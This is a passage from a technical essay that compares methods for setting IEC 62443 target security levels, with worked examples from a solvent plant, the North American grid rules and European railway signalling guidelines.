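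Braband acknowledges that the drafters offered the formula only as an example, but he thinks they meant it as a blueprint. It was quick to use, and an auditor could retrace the calculation because the same two scores always gave the same level. The scores themselves were less repeatable. For a critical impact, the target is IEC SL 1 if the attack's likelihood is rated remote, IEC SL 2 if unlikely, IEC SL 3 if possible and IEC SL 4 if likely. Two assessors who disagree by one category therefore usually disagree by a whole security level. Braband calls the approach dangerous because its users no longer have to think about the attack itself.

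The drafters do not appear to have published a reply. ISAGCA's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021), by Hal Thomas, is the closest thing to a later defence. ISAGCA says Thomas has co-chaired the ISA99 working group on security and safety. He also derives the target from the risk reduction a zone needs, but his example uses attacks per year instead of ranks. The owner finds the threat in a risk matrix and counts how far its likelihood must fall for the risk to become tolerable. Thomas assumes that each security level cuts the likelihood by a factor of about ten.

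Frequencies can be multiplied and divided, so this version avoids the problem with ranks. Its weak point is the factor of ten, which Thomas doesn't support with evidence from attacks. His bands are also uneven. Moving a threat from "likely" to "unlikely" takes two steps, which suggests IEC SL 2 and a hundredfold reduction. But "likely" covers everything from once in ten years to once in a thousand, and "unlikely" begins at once in 10,000 years, so a threat at the frequent end would need a thousandfold reduction.

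Marszal's severity-based method, described in *Security process hazard analysis review* (2016), leaves out likelihood. It takes the accidents from a plant's existing safety study and counts only those in which an intruder could also disable every safeguard. If one safeguard, such as a mechanical relief valve, is out of the intruder's reach, the accident sets no level. In his example of a reactor that could release toxic gas, adding an analogue relay to close a valve lowers the requirement from IEC SL 4 to none. The owner could not have identified this option from the 2015 formula, and it may well be cheaper than meeting IEC SL 4.

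### Starting from the attacker

Braband's alternative still defines the target level by the attacker and uses risk only as a check. In the 2017 version, the team first decides which attacker the system must withstand and writes down a matching vector. His example is (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 1), which gives confidentiality and availability only IEC SL 1, following a German railway guideline.

The team then places each threat scenario in a risk matrix by its likelihood and impact, without any multiplication. The organisation has agreed beforehand which cells are acceptable, and if all the safety scenarios fall in those cells, the team keeps the vector. If one does not, the team may have set the vector too low, or the scenario may involve a different kind of harm, such as lost reputation after a data breach, which calls for additional requirements.

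His 2016 paper shows how to correct a vector that is too low. It starts with IEC SL 1 in all seven positions and considers three scenarios:

- X is unlikely and minor, and the team accepts it.
- Y is unlikely but major. The weakness lies in logins and user rights, so the team raises the first two positions, giving (2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).
- Z is likely and moderate. The weakness lies in integrity, so the team raises the third position, giving (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1). If that is not enough, it tries (2, 2, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1).

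After each change the team reassesses all the scenarios, because a measure against one can affect the others. With the same positions, the rejected formula would give Y a risk of 8, and so IEC SL 1, and Z a risk of 12, and so IEC SL 2. It would not show that the problem was in logins or integrity.

The method is slower than the formula and depends on judgement at least twice, when the team chooses the attacker and when it decides that a higher level has made a scenario acceptable. Braband offers no data for the second decision, and Krisper's complaint about vague borders between categories also applies to this matrix. But a reviewer who doubts the 3 for integrity can dispute the reasoning in scenario Z.

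## The 2020 procedure for setting a plant's target levels

The 2020 edition of Part 3-2, which replaced the rejected draft, sets out a series of tasks for the asset owner. An owner who completes them has a target level for every zone and conduit. The edition has no formula for setting these levels, and largely leaves the owner to decide how a threat translates into a number. Its introduction, which iTeh Standards reproduces, warns that there is "no simple recipe" for securing an industrial control system.

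### The seven requirements

Part 3-2 numbers its tasks as zone and conduit requirements (ZCRs).

| Requirement | What the owner does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ZCR 1 | Identifies the system, its perimeter and all its access points | Inventory and network drawings |
| ZCR 2 | Makes an initial risk assessment | Worst-case risk |
| ZCR 3 | Divides the system into zones and conduits | Zone and conduit drawings |
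| ZCR 4 | Compares the initial risk with the tolerable risk | Decision on whether to continue to ZCR 5 |
| ZCR 5 | Assesses each zone and conduit in detail | Target levels and remaining risk |
| ZCR 6 | Documents requirements, assumptions and constraints | Security requirements specification |
| ZCR 7 | Has the responsible managers review the results | Approval |

In the initial assessment in ZCR 2, the assessors assume that an attack succeeds and estimate how much damage it could do. ISAGCA's guide to Part 3-2 describes this as setting the likelihood to one. For a hazardous process, the assessors can use accident studies that the plant's safety engineers have already done.

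In ZCR 3 the owner divides the plant into zones. An owner who can't separate the safety equipment from other equipment has to treat the whole shared zone as a safety zone. For example, if the solvent company had put the safety system on the controller's network, the operator's screen would have to meet the strictest target in the plant.

If the worst case is already tolerable, ZCR 4 lets the owner skip the detailed assessment, including the step that sets the target level, and go straight to the documentation. ISAGCA expects this to be rare, because a plant with such mild consequences would not need a safety system.

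ZCR 5 has thirteen steps, which the owner repeats for each zone and conduit. In steps 5.1 to 5.5 the team lists threats and vulnerabilities, rates the consequences, estimates the likelihood and combines the two into a risk, all without counting any countermeasures. Step 5.6 sets the target level. The team then compares the risk with the tolerable risk, takes existing countermeasures into account and works out the remaining risk. If that is too high, the company adds countermeasures, accepts the risk or transfers it, for example to an insurer.

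ZCR 6 turns the results into a specification for the integrator. The specification includes the tolerable risk and describes the threat environment, so later readers can see what the team was worried about. ZCR 7 requires approval from the managers responsible for the process. Outside facilitators, who often lead these assessments, have no authority to accept a risk of death on the company's behalf.

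### What the standard leaves open

Step 5.6 requires the owner to set a target, as a single number or a level vector, but does not prescribe how to derive it. At least two methods are in use. ISAGCA's guide uses Thomas's count of likelihood steps. SEQRED's *IEC 62443*, a consultancy's implementation guide, sets the target by identifying the realistic attacker. It gives the example of a chemical plant near a national border, which faces different threats from a small wastewater plant. The two methods may give different targets for the same plant, so Braband's objection that risk reduction and attacker type are different things still applies.

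Two informative annexes give guidance rather than requirements. Annex A is a single page on the security levels. Annex B has example scales for likelihood and consequence, and four risk matrices ranging in size from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5. Owners may use any of them or none. ISAGCA points out that most corporations already have a risk matrix and should use it to rank attacks alongside their other risks.

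Estimating the likelihood is harder. VDMA's *Applied Risk Management for Plant Operators & Asset Owners* (2025), a guide from the German machinery industry's association, follows Part 3-2 but borrows from other methods because the standard gives little technical detail on modelling threats and estimating likelihood. These include STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack on software, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that intruders have used.

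A target level also does not specify how the integrator should configure a firewall. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which derives network access rules from threat assessments, treats the level as a requirement for a zone's design and separately requires a rule for each device that may communicate across a conduit. The paper also cites earlier work that found the guidance on conduits thin.

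### The solvent plant from start to finish

The solvent company begins with ZCR 1 by defining the boundary of its system, which includes the safety system, the controller, the operator's screen and the planners' computers that receive the production figures. Its staff find three access points. Two are the office's internet connection and the socket where the service engineer plugs in a laptop. They remove the third, a modem that a former supplier used for remote maintenance.

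For ZCR 2, the worst case is that an intruder disables the safety shutdown, overheats the tank and kills an operator. The example scale that ISAGCA reproduces from Part 3-2 rates a death as high, a major injury as medium and a first-aid case as low. It also rates an outage at one site as medium if it lasts less than two days and high if it lasts more than seven, so a four-day outage has no rating.

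The company does not tolerate a possible death, so ZCR 4 requires the detailed assessment. Under ZCR 3, it has already divided the plant into office, control and safety zones, with a small separate zone for the service engineer's laptop.

For step 5.1, the team can use ISAGCA's list of five kinds of threat source: nation states, disgruntled employees or contractors, employees or contractors who make honest mistakes, criminals, and determined adversaries such as activists. The team also has to consider insiders who work with outsiders. To assess the risk, the team uses the example matrix, which has three consequence ratings and five likelihoods.

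| Likelihood | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Medium-high | High | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Possible | Medium-low | Medium | Medium-high |
| Unlikely | Low | Medium-low | Medium |
| Remote | Low | Low | Medium-low |

The first column gives likelihoods in words because ISAGCA's guide numbers them in two opposite ways. The matrix numbers them from 1 at the bottom to 5 at the top, but the accompanying scale runs the other way, from 1 for certain to 5 for remote. An assessor who used the scale's numbers in the matrix would rate a fatal attack as medium-low if it was certain and as high if it was remote.

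Suppose the company tolerates risks up to medium-low and considers an attack on any undefended zone likely. ISAGCA's method then sets each zone's target security level to the number of rows the zone must move down to bring its risk within that limit.

| Zone | Worst consequence | Main threat sources | Risk | Has to become | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Planners work without figures for a few hours (low) | Criminals sending infected attachments | Medium | Possible | IEC SL 1 |
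| Control | Spoiled batch, operator scalded by steam (medium) | Former contractor with a working password; criminals coming through the office | Medium-high | Unlikely | IEC SL 2 |
| Safety | Exploding tank, operator killed (high) | Specialist who rewrites the shutdown program; engineer with an infected laptop | High | Remote | IEC SL 3 |

The two readings of a level match only loosely. In the office row, the matrix gives IEC SL 1, whose definition covers accidents, but the main threat is a criminal.

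The control zone's rating also depends on whether the team counts the safety shutdown, a choice it could easily miss. An intruder who takes over the controller can overheat the tank, and only the shutdown then prevents an explosion. Under ISAGCA's guide, assessors rate consequences as if no safeguards existed. By that rule, an attack on the control zone could also kill someone, and the zone's target would be IEC SL 3. The company instead counts the shutdown because it sits in a separate zone with a stricter target. The control zone's lower target is reasonable only if an intruder there cannot reach the safety system. A conduit joins the two zones, so the company fits a device that lets data out of the safety zone but not in.

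The tolerable risk affects the targets as much as it did in the rejected formula. If the company tolerated medium risks, every target would fall by one level, to IEC SL 2 for the safety zone, IEC SL 1 for the control zone and no requirement for the office. The procedure improves on the formula because the company sets its own threshold and a manager has to sign it.

#### From targets to requirements

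Besides separate logins, the control zone needs some less obvious functions at IEC SL 2. ISASecure, which runs a certification programme for industrial products, explains them in *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024). The controller must prove its identity to the rest of the system, which makes it harder for an intruder's device to pose as the controller. The company must be able to adjust what each role may do. Remote sessions must be able to end after a period of inactivity, whereas a component at IEC SL 1 may leave them open indefinitely. The supplier must also protect the controller's factory test socket, through which someone could tamper with the device anywhere between the factory and the plant.

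The safety zone needs all of this and, at IEC SL 3, a second proof of identity. An attacker would gain little by reading the tank's pressure, so the company lowers the target for confidentiality to 1 and writes the zone's vector as (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 3).

#### A component that falls short

The company's existing safety controller reaches only IEC SL 2. It gives each engineer a separate login but can't require a second proof of identity. Under ISAGCA's method, the team has to recommend a way to close this gap between capability and target.

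Replacing the controller would mean a long shutdown, so the company looks for a compensating countermeasure. The controller has a key switch that blocks program changes unless someone turns it. The company locks the key in a cabinet, and the shift supervisor records who takes it. Anyone rewriting the shutdown program now needs a password and a physical key, which comes close to two proofs of identity. The controller's capability level is still IEC SL 2, so the company has to explain in the specification why it thinks the zone as a whole meets IEC SL 3.

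The switch gives no protection if an engineer leaves the key in it after the last program change. ISAGCA warns that technical measures in general fail when an organisation lacks the procedures to sustain them. The company therefore adds a procedure for the key, and whoever checks the finished installation should look at the switch.

The team then estimates the remaining risk. ISAGCA's method is circular at this step because the team estimates the new likelihood from the level its countermeasures reach, using the same factor of ten per level, taken from Thomas, that the target is based on. In this calculation, countermeasures at IEC SL 3 therefore always deliver the three steps that the target required. The comparison can reveal missing functions, but not functions that are present and fail to stop attackers. A manager who approves the result under ZCR 7 accepts the assumed factor of ten as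 well as the remaining risk.

### Which levels owners choose

As a rule of thumb, the consultancy SEQRED recommends IEC SL 2 for a plant's operator stations, IEC SL 3 for safety systems and IEC SL 1 for building management. It also considers IEC SL 2 the practical minimum for operators under NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of essential services. That minimum is an interpretation, since the directive, as VDMA quotes it, requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures. It is therefore debatable whether a small waterworks needs the same level as a refinery.

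ISASecure also recommends at least IEC SL 2 for off-the-shelf components, mainly because intentional attacks on industrial systems are increasing and IEC SL 1, by definition, does not address them. A second reason is that weak components limit the whole system. For example, a control system may be able to check the identity of every device on its network, but the check works only for devices that support it.

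The recommendation is for the most expensive step on the scale, at least in the number of requirements.

| Level | Component requirements and enhancements | Added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| IEC SL 1 | 50 | 50 |
| IEC SL 2 | 93 | 43 |
| IEC SL 3 | 116 | 23 |
| IEC SL 4 | 122 | 6 |

These totals cover four types of component, so a single controller has to meet fewer requirements. IEC SL 2 nearly doubles the list, while IEC SL 4 adds only six requirements, although it assumes an attacker with far more resources. ISASecure's parent organisation represents asset owners and suppliers as well as certification bodies, and certifiers benefit when buyers ask for higher levels. The argument from the definitions still seems sound, since few owners would say they want protection only against accidents.

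Recommendations from consultants and certifiers are a poor guide to what owners actually choose. A survey of installed plants would be much better evidence, but none of these publications contains one.

Published examples are mostly teaching aids. Automation World's *The Right Level of Security for Your Plant* divides a cake factory into zones for raw materials, mixing, baking and packaging, and rates the consequences in each as high, medium or low to help choose the target level. *Aim for Security*, from the engineering contractor Interstates, does something similar for a biodiesel plant, with zones for the production process, the safety systems and the loading of finished goods.

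VDMA's example is more detailed. Its typical factory has an enterprise network with a medium impact rating, an industrial network with a high rating, and a buffer zone between them. The buffer zone is also rated high because it contains the systems that coordinate production. Each zone takes the rating of its most critical asset, so one important machine raises the rating of everything else in its zone, and an owner can save money by drawing smaller zones. The guide leaves out safety systems on the grounds that many small and medium-sized companies have none or manage them under separate rules. It also assesses only assets, although the standard requires owners to assess conduits as well. A company that copied it for the solvent plant would leave out both the shutdown system and the link to it.

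### How far assessors agree

If two competent teams assessed the same plant, they should reach similar targets. Two preprints have tested something close to this with language models.

*AI-Driven Risk Assessment for Critical Infrastructure Based on IEC 62443* (2026) gave several AI models the same description of an industrial system and the same tasks based on Part 3-2. Each model worked in a single pass. The researchers compared successive models from one family, leading models from different vendors, and a more expensive model against the leading ones. The models differed notably in how they structured threat scenarios, how finely they divided the system into zones, which target levels they assigned and what they assumed about keeping the plant operable.

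The models' levels are hard to compare because their zones differ. If one model puts the controller and the safety system in the same zone and another separates them, their targets apply to different things. The researchers judged the assessments by their structure and internal consistency, without a correct answer to compare them with, so the study can't show which model was right. Each model did the task only once, so the study also can't show how much its answers would vary between attempts. Even so, the models chose different targets from the same facts and instructions, which fits a procedure that leaves so much open.

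A companion preprint, *An Exploratory Qualitative Comparison of Human Expert and AI-Based IEC 62443 Risk*, compared one language model with a team of human experts on a shared system description. The two differed in the threats they identified, the risks they prioritized and the coherence of their architectures. The researchers concluded that the model could complement experts but not replace them. Because the study included only one human team, it can't show whether these differences came from a weakness in the model or from ordinary disagreement between assessors. Neither study measured how closely human teams agree with each other, which an asset owner would want to know when hiring one.

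### The argument for consequence-based levels

River Caudle, who sells training on the subject, argued in November 2025 that security levels should follow the consequences of an attack, because operators cannot predict their attackers. A training module from PERA makes the same argument with the example of an unpatched safety system that controls a high-pressure process. A teenager could exploit the flaw with a downloaded tool, which would make the attack an IEC SL 2 threat, but the explosion would be as bad as one caused by a government. The module therefore recommends walking through the plant and setting each system's level by the worst outcome that could follow if someone took full control of it. A system that controls a critical valve would get IEC SL 4.

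This is practical because a plant's engineers can tell, without intelligence reports, what happens when a valve opens at the wrong moment. According to the module, managers who hear that they must defend against a foreign government may conclude that they can't afford to and do less, whereas they are used to paying for protection against explosions.

The objection partly misdescribes the standard. IEC SL 4 does not mean a state attacker, and the definitions do not imply that an unskilled attacker can do only minor damage. Part 3-2 also begins with consequences. ZCR 2 assumes that the attack succeeds, and the solvent company identified a death as its worst case before anyone had discussed who might cause it. The module's comparison with safety integrity levels is too simple, because safety engineers consider both how often a dangerous situation arises and how bad it would be.

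But the argument does expose a weakness later in the procedure, in step 5.4. In the example matrix, a fatal attack with a remote likelihood is a medium-low risk, which the solvent company tolerates. An owner who feels sure that nobody would attack a solvent plant can use that cell to avoid almost any requirement, and has little evidence for or against that belief. ISAGCA's guide describes a method from Idaho National Laboratory that avoids this problem by assuming throughout that an attacker who targets a critical system will succeed. Marszal's method also leaves out likelihood.

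### The North American grid rules

Electricity companies in North America already work under a scheme based on consequences. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the grid, and the US energy regulator FERC approves them. Under NERC's *CIP-002-8*, companies rate the computer systems that could affect the high-voltage grid as high, medium or low impact based on the facility, without reference to an attacker.

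- High impact covers the main control centres, such as those that balance supply and demand for at least 3,000 MW of generation.
- Medium impact covers, among others, systems at power plants of at least 1,500 MW and at transmission facilities operating at 500 kV or more.
- Low impact covers the remaining systems at control centres, substations, power plants and similar sites.

Companies score a substation between 200 and 499 kV by adding 700 points for each line of 200 to 299 kV and 1,300 points for each line of 300 to 499 kV. The substation is medium impact if it connects to at least three others and has more than 3,000 points. For example, a substation with three 345 kV lines to three other substations has 3,900 points, so it is medium impact. A substation with three 230 kV lines has only 2,100 points, so it is low impact unless another criterion applies.

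Two assessors with the same network map should nearly always agree on these ratings, but no one can claim the same for targets under Part 3-2. NERC can also test its thresholds by simulation, which the committee behind IEC 62443 could not do for "moderate resources". The new version sets a limit of 6,000 points for certain transmission control centres, and NERC studied 22 companies near the limit under a range of power-flow scenarios. According to FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026), none showed an effect on the grid that would merit a medium rating, even though some were above the limit. The limit therefore seems cautious.

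The rule for power plants also rewards good design. It covers only shared systems that could disrupt at least 1,500 MW within 15 minutes. If a 1,600 MW plant has four units with entirely separate controls, none of those control systems meets this criterion.

The scheme's weakness is that it rates each facility separately. Three 600 MW plants may all be low impact, but an attacker who shuts them down together removes 1,800 MW, more than the threshold for a medium rating. Most grid systems are low impact, so they have fewer security requirements. FERC's Order No. 918, published in the Federal Register (2026), approved extra controls for low-impact sites because a coordinated attack on many of them could do much greater harm. The sites will have to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic.

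These controls are meant for an attacker who comes in over the network, perhaps with stolen login details, and can strike several sites at once. They would do little against an angry employee standing in a substation. The public comments on the rule were also about attackers. Tammer Haddad pointed to Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against US infrastructure, and argued that requiring sites to detect intruders but not to respond lets the intruders stay. FERC declined to add a duty to respond, partly because the sites already need incident response plans. NERC could rate the sites without discussing attackers, but both NERC and its critics had to discuss them when choosing the controls.

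In PERA's example, too, installing the missing patch or cutting the network path to the safety system would stop the teenager, and neither requires IEC SL 4. Idaho National Laboratory's method starts from consequences and ignores likelihood, but it then maps the steps an attacker would take to cause those consequences.

In the solvent plant, Caudle's rule would raise the safety zone from IEC SL 3 to IEC SL 4, because an explosion could kill someone. The stricter login at that level would not stop the service engineer, who is authorized to log in and could still plug in the infected laptop. The team would find that route by going through its list of threat sources, whatever level it had assigned to the zone.

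## Railway signalling: target levels from attacker scores

Part 3-2 leaves the owner to choose a method for setting target levels. German railway engineers had already published one, the guideline VDE V 0831-104, in October 2015, two months after the rejected draft formula went out for comment. In their method, a team scores the attacker's resources and knowledge, then looks up the level in a small table. European railway groups later reused the table in a different method and then dropped it.

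### Open tracks, old equipment and safety approval

The central device in railway signalling is the interlocking, which controls signals and points and prevents conflicting train movements. A modern interlocking is a computer in a protected building, but the signals, points and train detectors it controls stand beside the track. In *A Security Architecture for Railway Signalling*, which describes Deutsche Bahn's plans, Schlehuber, Heinrich and colleagues (2020) consider it infeasible to protect such a scattered system the way a factory protects its premises. A railway with tens of thousands of kilometres of track mostly can't lock its equipment away and count the lock as a countermeasure, as the solvent company can with its control room.

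Signalling equipment also stays in service for decades. Contracts usually demand support for more than 25 years, according to Braband, and many mechanical and relay interlockings have lasted much longer. CER's *Practical guidance on the implementation of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which railway associations wrote together, gives a life of up to 50 years for some products. Choosing the attacker at the design stage therefore means guessing who the attackers will be over several decades.

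A bad guess is harder to correct because the national safety authority must explicitly approve any change to the signalling system that might affect safety, which can take a long time. The need for approval also influences the choice of method, because Braband finds subjective probabilities hard to defend to an authority that has to accept the result.

The existing safety rules covered only part of what was needed. DIN and VDE's *Electric signalling systems for railways* (2015) points out that EN 50126, the main European standard for railway reliability and safety, left out protection against vandalism and similar human actions. The rules do cover much of IEC SL 1, because they already deal with accidents. Braband counted 41 requirements at that level in Part 3-3. Railway safety standards directly covered more than half of them, and ordinary good practice covered about another quarter. The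 rest mostly concerned keeping the system available and tracing what people had done. He proposed that every safety-related signalling system should meet all 41, without a separate security certificate. The remaining task is to decide which zones need more than IEC SL 1.

### The German matrix

The team first decides whether anyone could maliciously attack the zone or conduit at all. If not, it gets IEC SL 1 for all seven foundational requirements. Otherwise the team scores a realistic attacker from 2 to 4 on two scales. Resources are low, medium or extended, and knowledge is common, system-specific or extended. The two scores together give a preliminary level:

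| | Low resources (R2) | Medium resources (R3) | Extended resources (R4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge (K2) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| System-specific knowledge (K3) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Extended knowledge (K4) | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Every cell contains the higher of the two scores, except that an attacker with extended knowledge and low resources gets 3 instead of 4. The guideline's rationale is that an attacker with more resources than skills can use the resources to acquire the skills, and evidently that the reverse is harder.

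The angry engineer at the solvent plant fits none of the standard's four definitions. If they are read as upper limits, resisting her requires IEC SL 4. Scoring the two attributes separately gives her K4 and R2, which the matrix converts to a 3.

When several attackers are realistic, the team uses the highest preliminary level (PSL). It then applies three railway factors, each of which is 0 or 1:

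SL = PSL − max{ORT, NAC, POT}

- ORT, for location, is 1 if the attacker needs access to the site.
- NAC, for traceability, is 1 if the railway could trace and identify the attacker.
- POT, for potential damage, is 1 if the attack has little or no effect on safety.

Because the formula uses the largest of the three values, the level never falls by more than 1. For example, a criminal gang with medium resources and system-specific knowledge has a preliminary level of 3. The target stays at IEC SL 3 if the gang can forge signal commands remotely without leaving a trace. It drops to IEC SL 2 if the gang has to open a trackside cabinet, and it doesn't drop further even if the railway could also identify the gang.

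The formula avoids the main fault of the rejected draft, which multiplied ranks. The scores only select a cell, and subtracting 1 means moving down one level. But because of the subtraction, the same level can stand for very different attackers. IEC SL 2 on a drawing may mean a weak attacker on the network or a much stronger one who has to reach the site. At the bottom of the scale, an attacker with low resources and common knowledge who needs site access gets IEC SL 1, which by definition covers only accidents. This is odd, because the team has already decided that someone may attack on purpose. The team then relies on the site to stop that attacker, although open sites were one reason for writing a railway method.

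### One number becomes a vector

The formula yields a single number, and the guideline has a default rule for turning it into seven. Data confidentiality and resource availability get IEC SL 1 because they have little effect on safety. The other five groups depend on one another, so they all get the calculated level. A result of 3 becomes (3,3,3,1,3,3,1), and the only other possible targets are:

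- (1,1,1,1,1,1,1)
- (2,2,2,1,2,2,1)
- (4,4,4,1,4,4,1)

This reduces the 16,384 possible vectors to four, each at least as strong as the one before it in every position. Buyers of signalling equipment can therefore rank the four as targets, which they can't do with most pairs of the original vectors.

The low level for availability follows from a safety engineer's view of the railway, in which a stopped train is safe. Passengers and operators may see it differently. Braband notes that nearly all the successful attacks on railways up to that time had interrupted service, so the default vector sets its lowest requirement for the type of attack that had succeeded most often. Schlehuber and colleagues agree that confidentiality is not an important target in signalling, except for passwords and cryptographic keys, because a thief who has the keys can impersonate the interlocking.

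Schlehuber and colleagues applied the German guideline to Deutsche Bahn's new interlockings, and their risk analysis gave IEC SL 2 or 3 for every zone. In the resulting design, small security boxes beside the track encrypt the traffic to and from the signals, and an alarm goes off if someone opens the housing. The boxes are separate from the safety equipment, so engineers can update them without repeating the safety approval. When a new flaw appears, the operator can change the filtering rules to block an attack while the fix is being tested.

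Part 3-3 has no guidance on securing conduits, so the team had to work out their protection largely by itself. Between zones of equal level, the boxes' encryption and basic filtering suffice. Conduits between zones of different levels run through a gateway that inspects the traffic and passes only permitted connections.

### Why motivation has no score

IEC 62443 also describes attackers by their motivation, but the German matrix does not include it. DIN and VDE (2015) list rating tables for the attacker's means, resources and knowledge in the guideline's contents, but none for motivation.

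Motivation has no separate score because it depends on where an attack takes place and whether the railway can trace it. Someone who has to get into a railway cabinet and risks prosecution needs a stronger motive than someone attacking remotely from another country. The factors for location and traceability already capture this difference, so scoring motivation as well would count it twice. Leaving it out also means the team doesn't have to guess how determined an attacker is.

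The argument works for attackers who fear being caught. A terrorist group that intends to claim responsibility loses nothing if the railway identifies it, yet NAC lowers its level from 4 to 3, just as it would for a cautious thief. Motivation also enters the assessment when the team decides which attackers are "realistic". The team can hardly judge whether a foreign government is a realistic attacker of a branch line without asking why it would attack one.

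### The European guideline of 2023

The *(Cyber) Security Guideline* (2023) by EUG, OCORA and EULYNX makes that decision explicit. EUG is the users' group for ERTMS, Europe's common train control system. EULYNX, OCORA and a fourth partner, RCA, are railway initiatives to harmonise requirements for modular signalling equipment. The groups considered the German guideline's location factor very useful, but noted that few people outside Germany used the guideline, which was a national pre-standard.

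Their method reverses the roles of attacker and damage. The damage sets the level, and the attacker only limits it:

1. The team lists threats, for instance from the catalogue of the German cybersecurity agency BSI, and assigns each one to the foundational requirements it concerns.
2. The impact of each threat gives an initial level (iSL).
3. If nobody can attack the zone from a distance, the team subtracts 1 (LOC = 1).
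4. If the result is above the ceiling set by the strongest attacker, the team lowers it to the ceiling.
5. Each foundational requirement gets the highest level among its threats.

In one line, the level for a threat is min{iSL − LOC, ceiling}. The ceiling comes from the same matrix as in the German guideline, applied to a list of seven attackers:

| Attacker | Knowledge | Resources | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
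| State organisation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Terrorist organisation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Competing supplier | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Criminal organisation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Activist | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Hacker | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Insider | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The team may exclude attackers it does not expect. In the groups' example, the operator of a small line outside the critical infrastructure might exclude state attackers. This alone does not lower the highest attacker score, because terrorist organisations and competing suppliers also score 4. The highest score falls to 3 only if the operator excludes all three.

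Even then, the ceiling depends on how the team reads the rule. The groups take the highest knowledge and the highest resources among the remaining attackers and look up that pair, rather than taking the highest level in the last column. After the three exclusions, the highest knowledge is the insider's 4 and the highest resources are the criminals' 3, for which the matrix gives 4. The ceiling falls to 3 only if the team also excludes insiders. Combining the scores makes sense even though none of the remaining attackers has both, because a gang that bribes a signalling technician has exactly these scores. Gabriel (2018) includes recruited employees in his category of internal attackers.

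#### A worked vector

The groups give {1,2,3,3,2,1,3} as an example result but don't give the threats behind it. The threats below are invented. They would produce this result for an interlocking that attackers can reach over a network, assuming a ceiling of 3 and impacts that give initial levels from 1 to 4.

| Threat | Foundational requirement | Initial level | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor opens a read-only display | Identification and authentication | 1 | 1 |
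| Technician changes a setting outside their role | Use control | 2 | 2 |
| Forged message turns a signal green | System integrity | 4 | 3 |
| Altered maintenance record | System integrity | 2 | 2 |
| Thief copies the cryptographic keys | Data confidentiality | 3 | 3 |
| Office traffic enters the signalling network | Restricted data flow | 2 | 2 |
| Alarm reaches the security centre late | Timely response to events | 1 | 1 |
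| Flood of traffic stops the trains | Resource availability | 3 | 3 |

System integrity has two threats and takes the higher level, 3. The ceiling affects only the forged message.

The groups also reduce a vector to a single target by taking its maximum, which here is IEC SL 3. Microchip's rule for products takes the minimum. Both rules are cautious, since the maximum keeps a buyer from asking for too little and the minimum keeps a supplier from promising too much. However, an integrator who applied SL 3 to all seven requirement groups would pay for logins and alarms that the assessment did not call for.

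This vector is higher than the German one (3,3,3,1,3,3,1) for confidentiality and availability, equal for integrity and lower for the other four groups. Availability is higher because a standstill counts as serious damage. The mix of levels also shows why Braband wanted to keep five of the groups at the same level. With identification at IEC SL 1, staff may share a login, which is a weak basis for stopping forged signal commands at IEC SL 3.

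#### Where the two methods disagree

Suppose the strongest realistic attacker is the criminal gang, with a level of 3, and the railway could not trace the attack.

| Attack | German guideline | 2023 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| From a distance, catastrophic | 3 | min{4 − 0, 3} = 3 |
| Site access needed, catastrophic | 3 − 1 = 2 | min{4 − 1, 3} = 3 |
| From a distance, little harm | 3 − 1 = 2 | min{1 − 0, 3} = 1 |

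The second row differs because the two methods take their steps in a different order. German engineers start from the gang's level and subtract 1, whereas the European groups start from the damage and apply the ceiling last. No threat can exceed 3 in a zone that nobody can reach from a distance, so excluding attackers there does not lower the target. The third row shows that the European method responds more strongly to the size of the damage. That seems sensible for a railway with many minor systems, although it brings the target closer to the consequence-based levels that Caudle recommends and further from the standard's definitions.

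### Who may exclude an attacker

Excluding an attacker as unrealistic can lower the requirements for a whole railway, so it matters who decides. Under the German guideline, the operator and the safety authority decide together which attackers the system must withstand. The 2023 guideline does not specify who decides. An operator who pays for the security measures has an incentive to dismiss attackers as unrealistic, while the safety authority does not. However, the authority may not know much about foreign intelligence services. The European groups suggest consulting threat analyses from government organisations.

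The groups require exclusions to be rechecked periodically because the reasons for them may change, but they set no interval. Alternatively, the operator can prepare to deal with the excluded attacker within reasonable time and effort, for example through extra layers of defence, monitoring or plans for running a reduced service.

Attackers' reasons for targeting a railway can change well within the life of an interlocking. it-daily reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has moved rail into its "risk zone" of sectors whose importance exceeds their preparedness. One reason is the growing role of railways in military logistics, which makes them more attractive to attackers. A small line that excluded state attackers because it seemed of no interest to them would have to reassess that decision if an army started using it.

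In the worked example, including state attackers again would raise both the ceiling and the target level for system integrity to 4. IEC SL 4 adds only six component requirements to IEC SL 3, but meeting them could require new hardware and a new safety approval, and take a long time. A fixed review date, plus a review whenever the use of a line changes, would help. Buying equipment that can support the higher level from the start would probably help more.

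The groups describe rail as a possible target for terrorists who want to unsettle the population. An operator that accepts this description has a ceiling of 4 whether or not it considers governments a threat, so most main-line operators hardly need to decide that question.

### Insiders

The 2023 guideline gives insiders a level of 3 but warns that the standard approach does not apply to them. The groups reason that some IEC 62443 measures are useless against an employee or supplier, who can easily get access. Gabriel makes the same point about perimeter protection, which insiders don't have to get past because they are legitimately in the system.

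The difficulty is that the level requires controls an insider can already pass. Like the angry engineer, a signalling technician already has the second proof of identity required at IEC SL 3, and raising the level to 4 would add more proofs of the same kind.

The location factors make this worse. Both methods subtract 1 when an attacker has to be on site, but technicians go there every day and have a key. Under the German formula, an insider with extended knowledge and low resources drops from 3 to 2 because of an obstacle they don't face. Traceability is a better reason to lower the level, since a named login and a good log may well deter an employee who wants to keep their job, though they would not deter someone who has just lost theirs.

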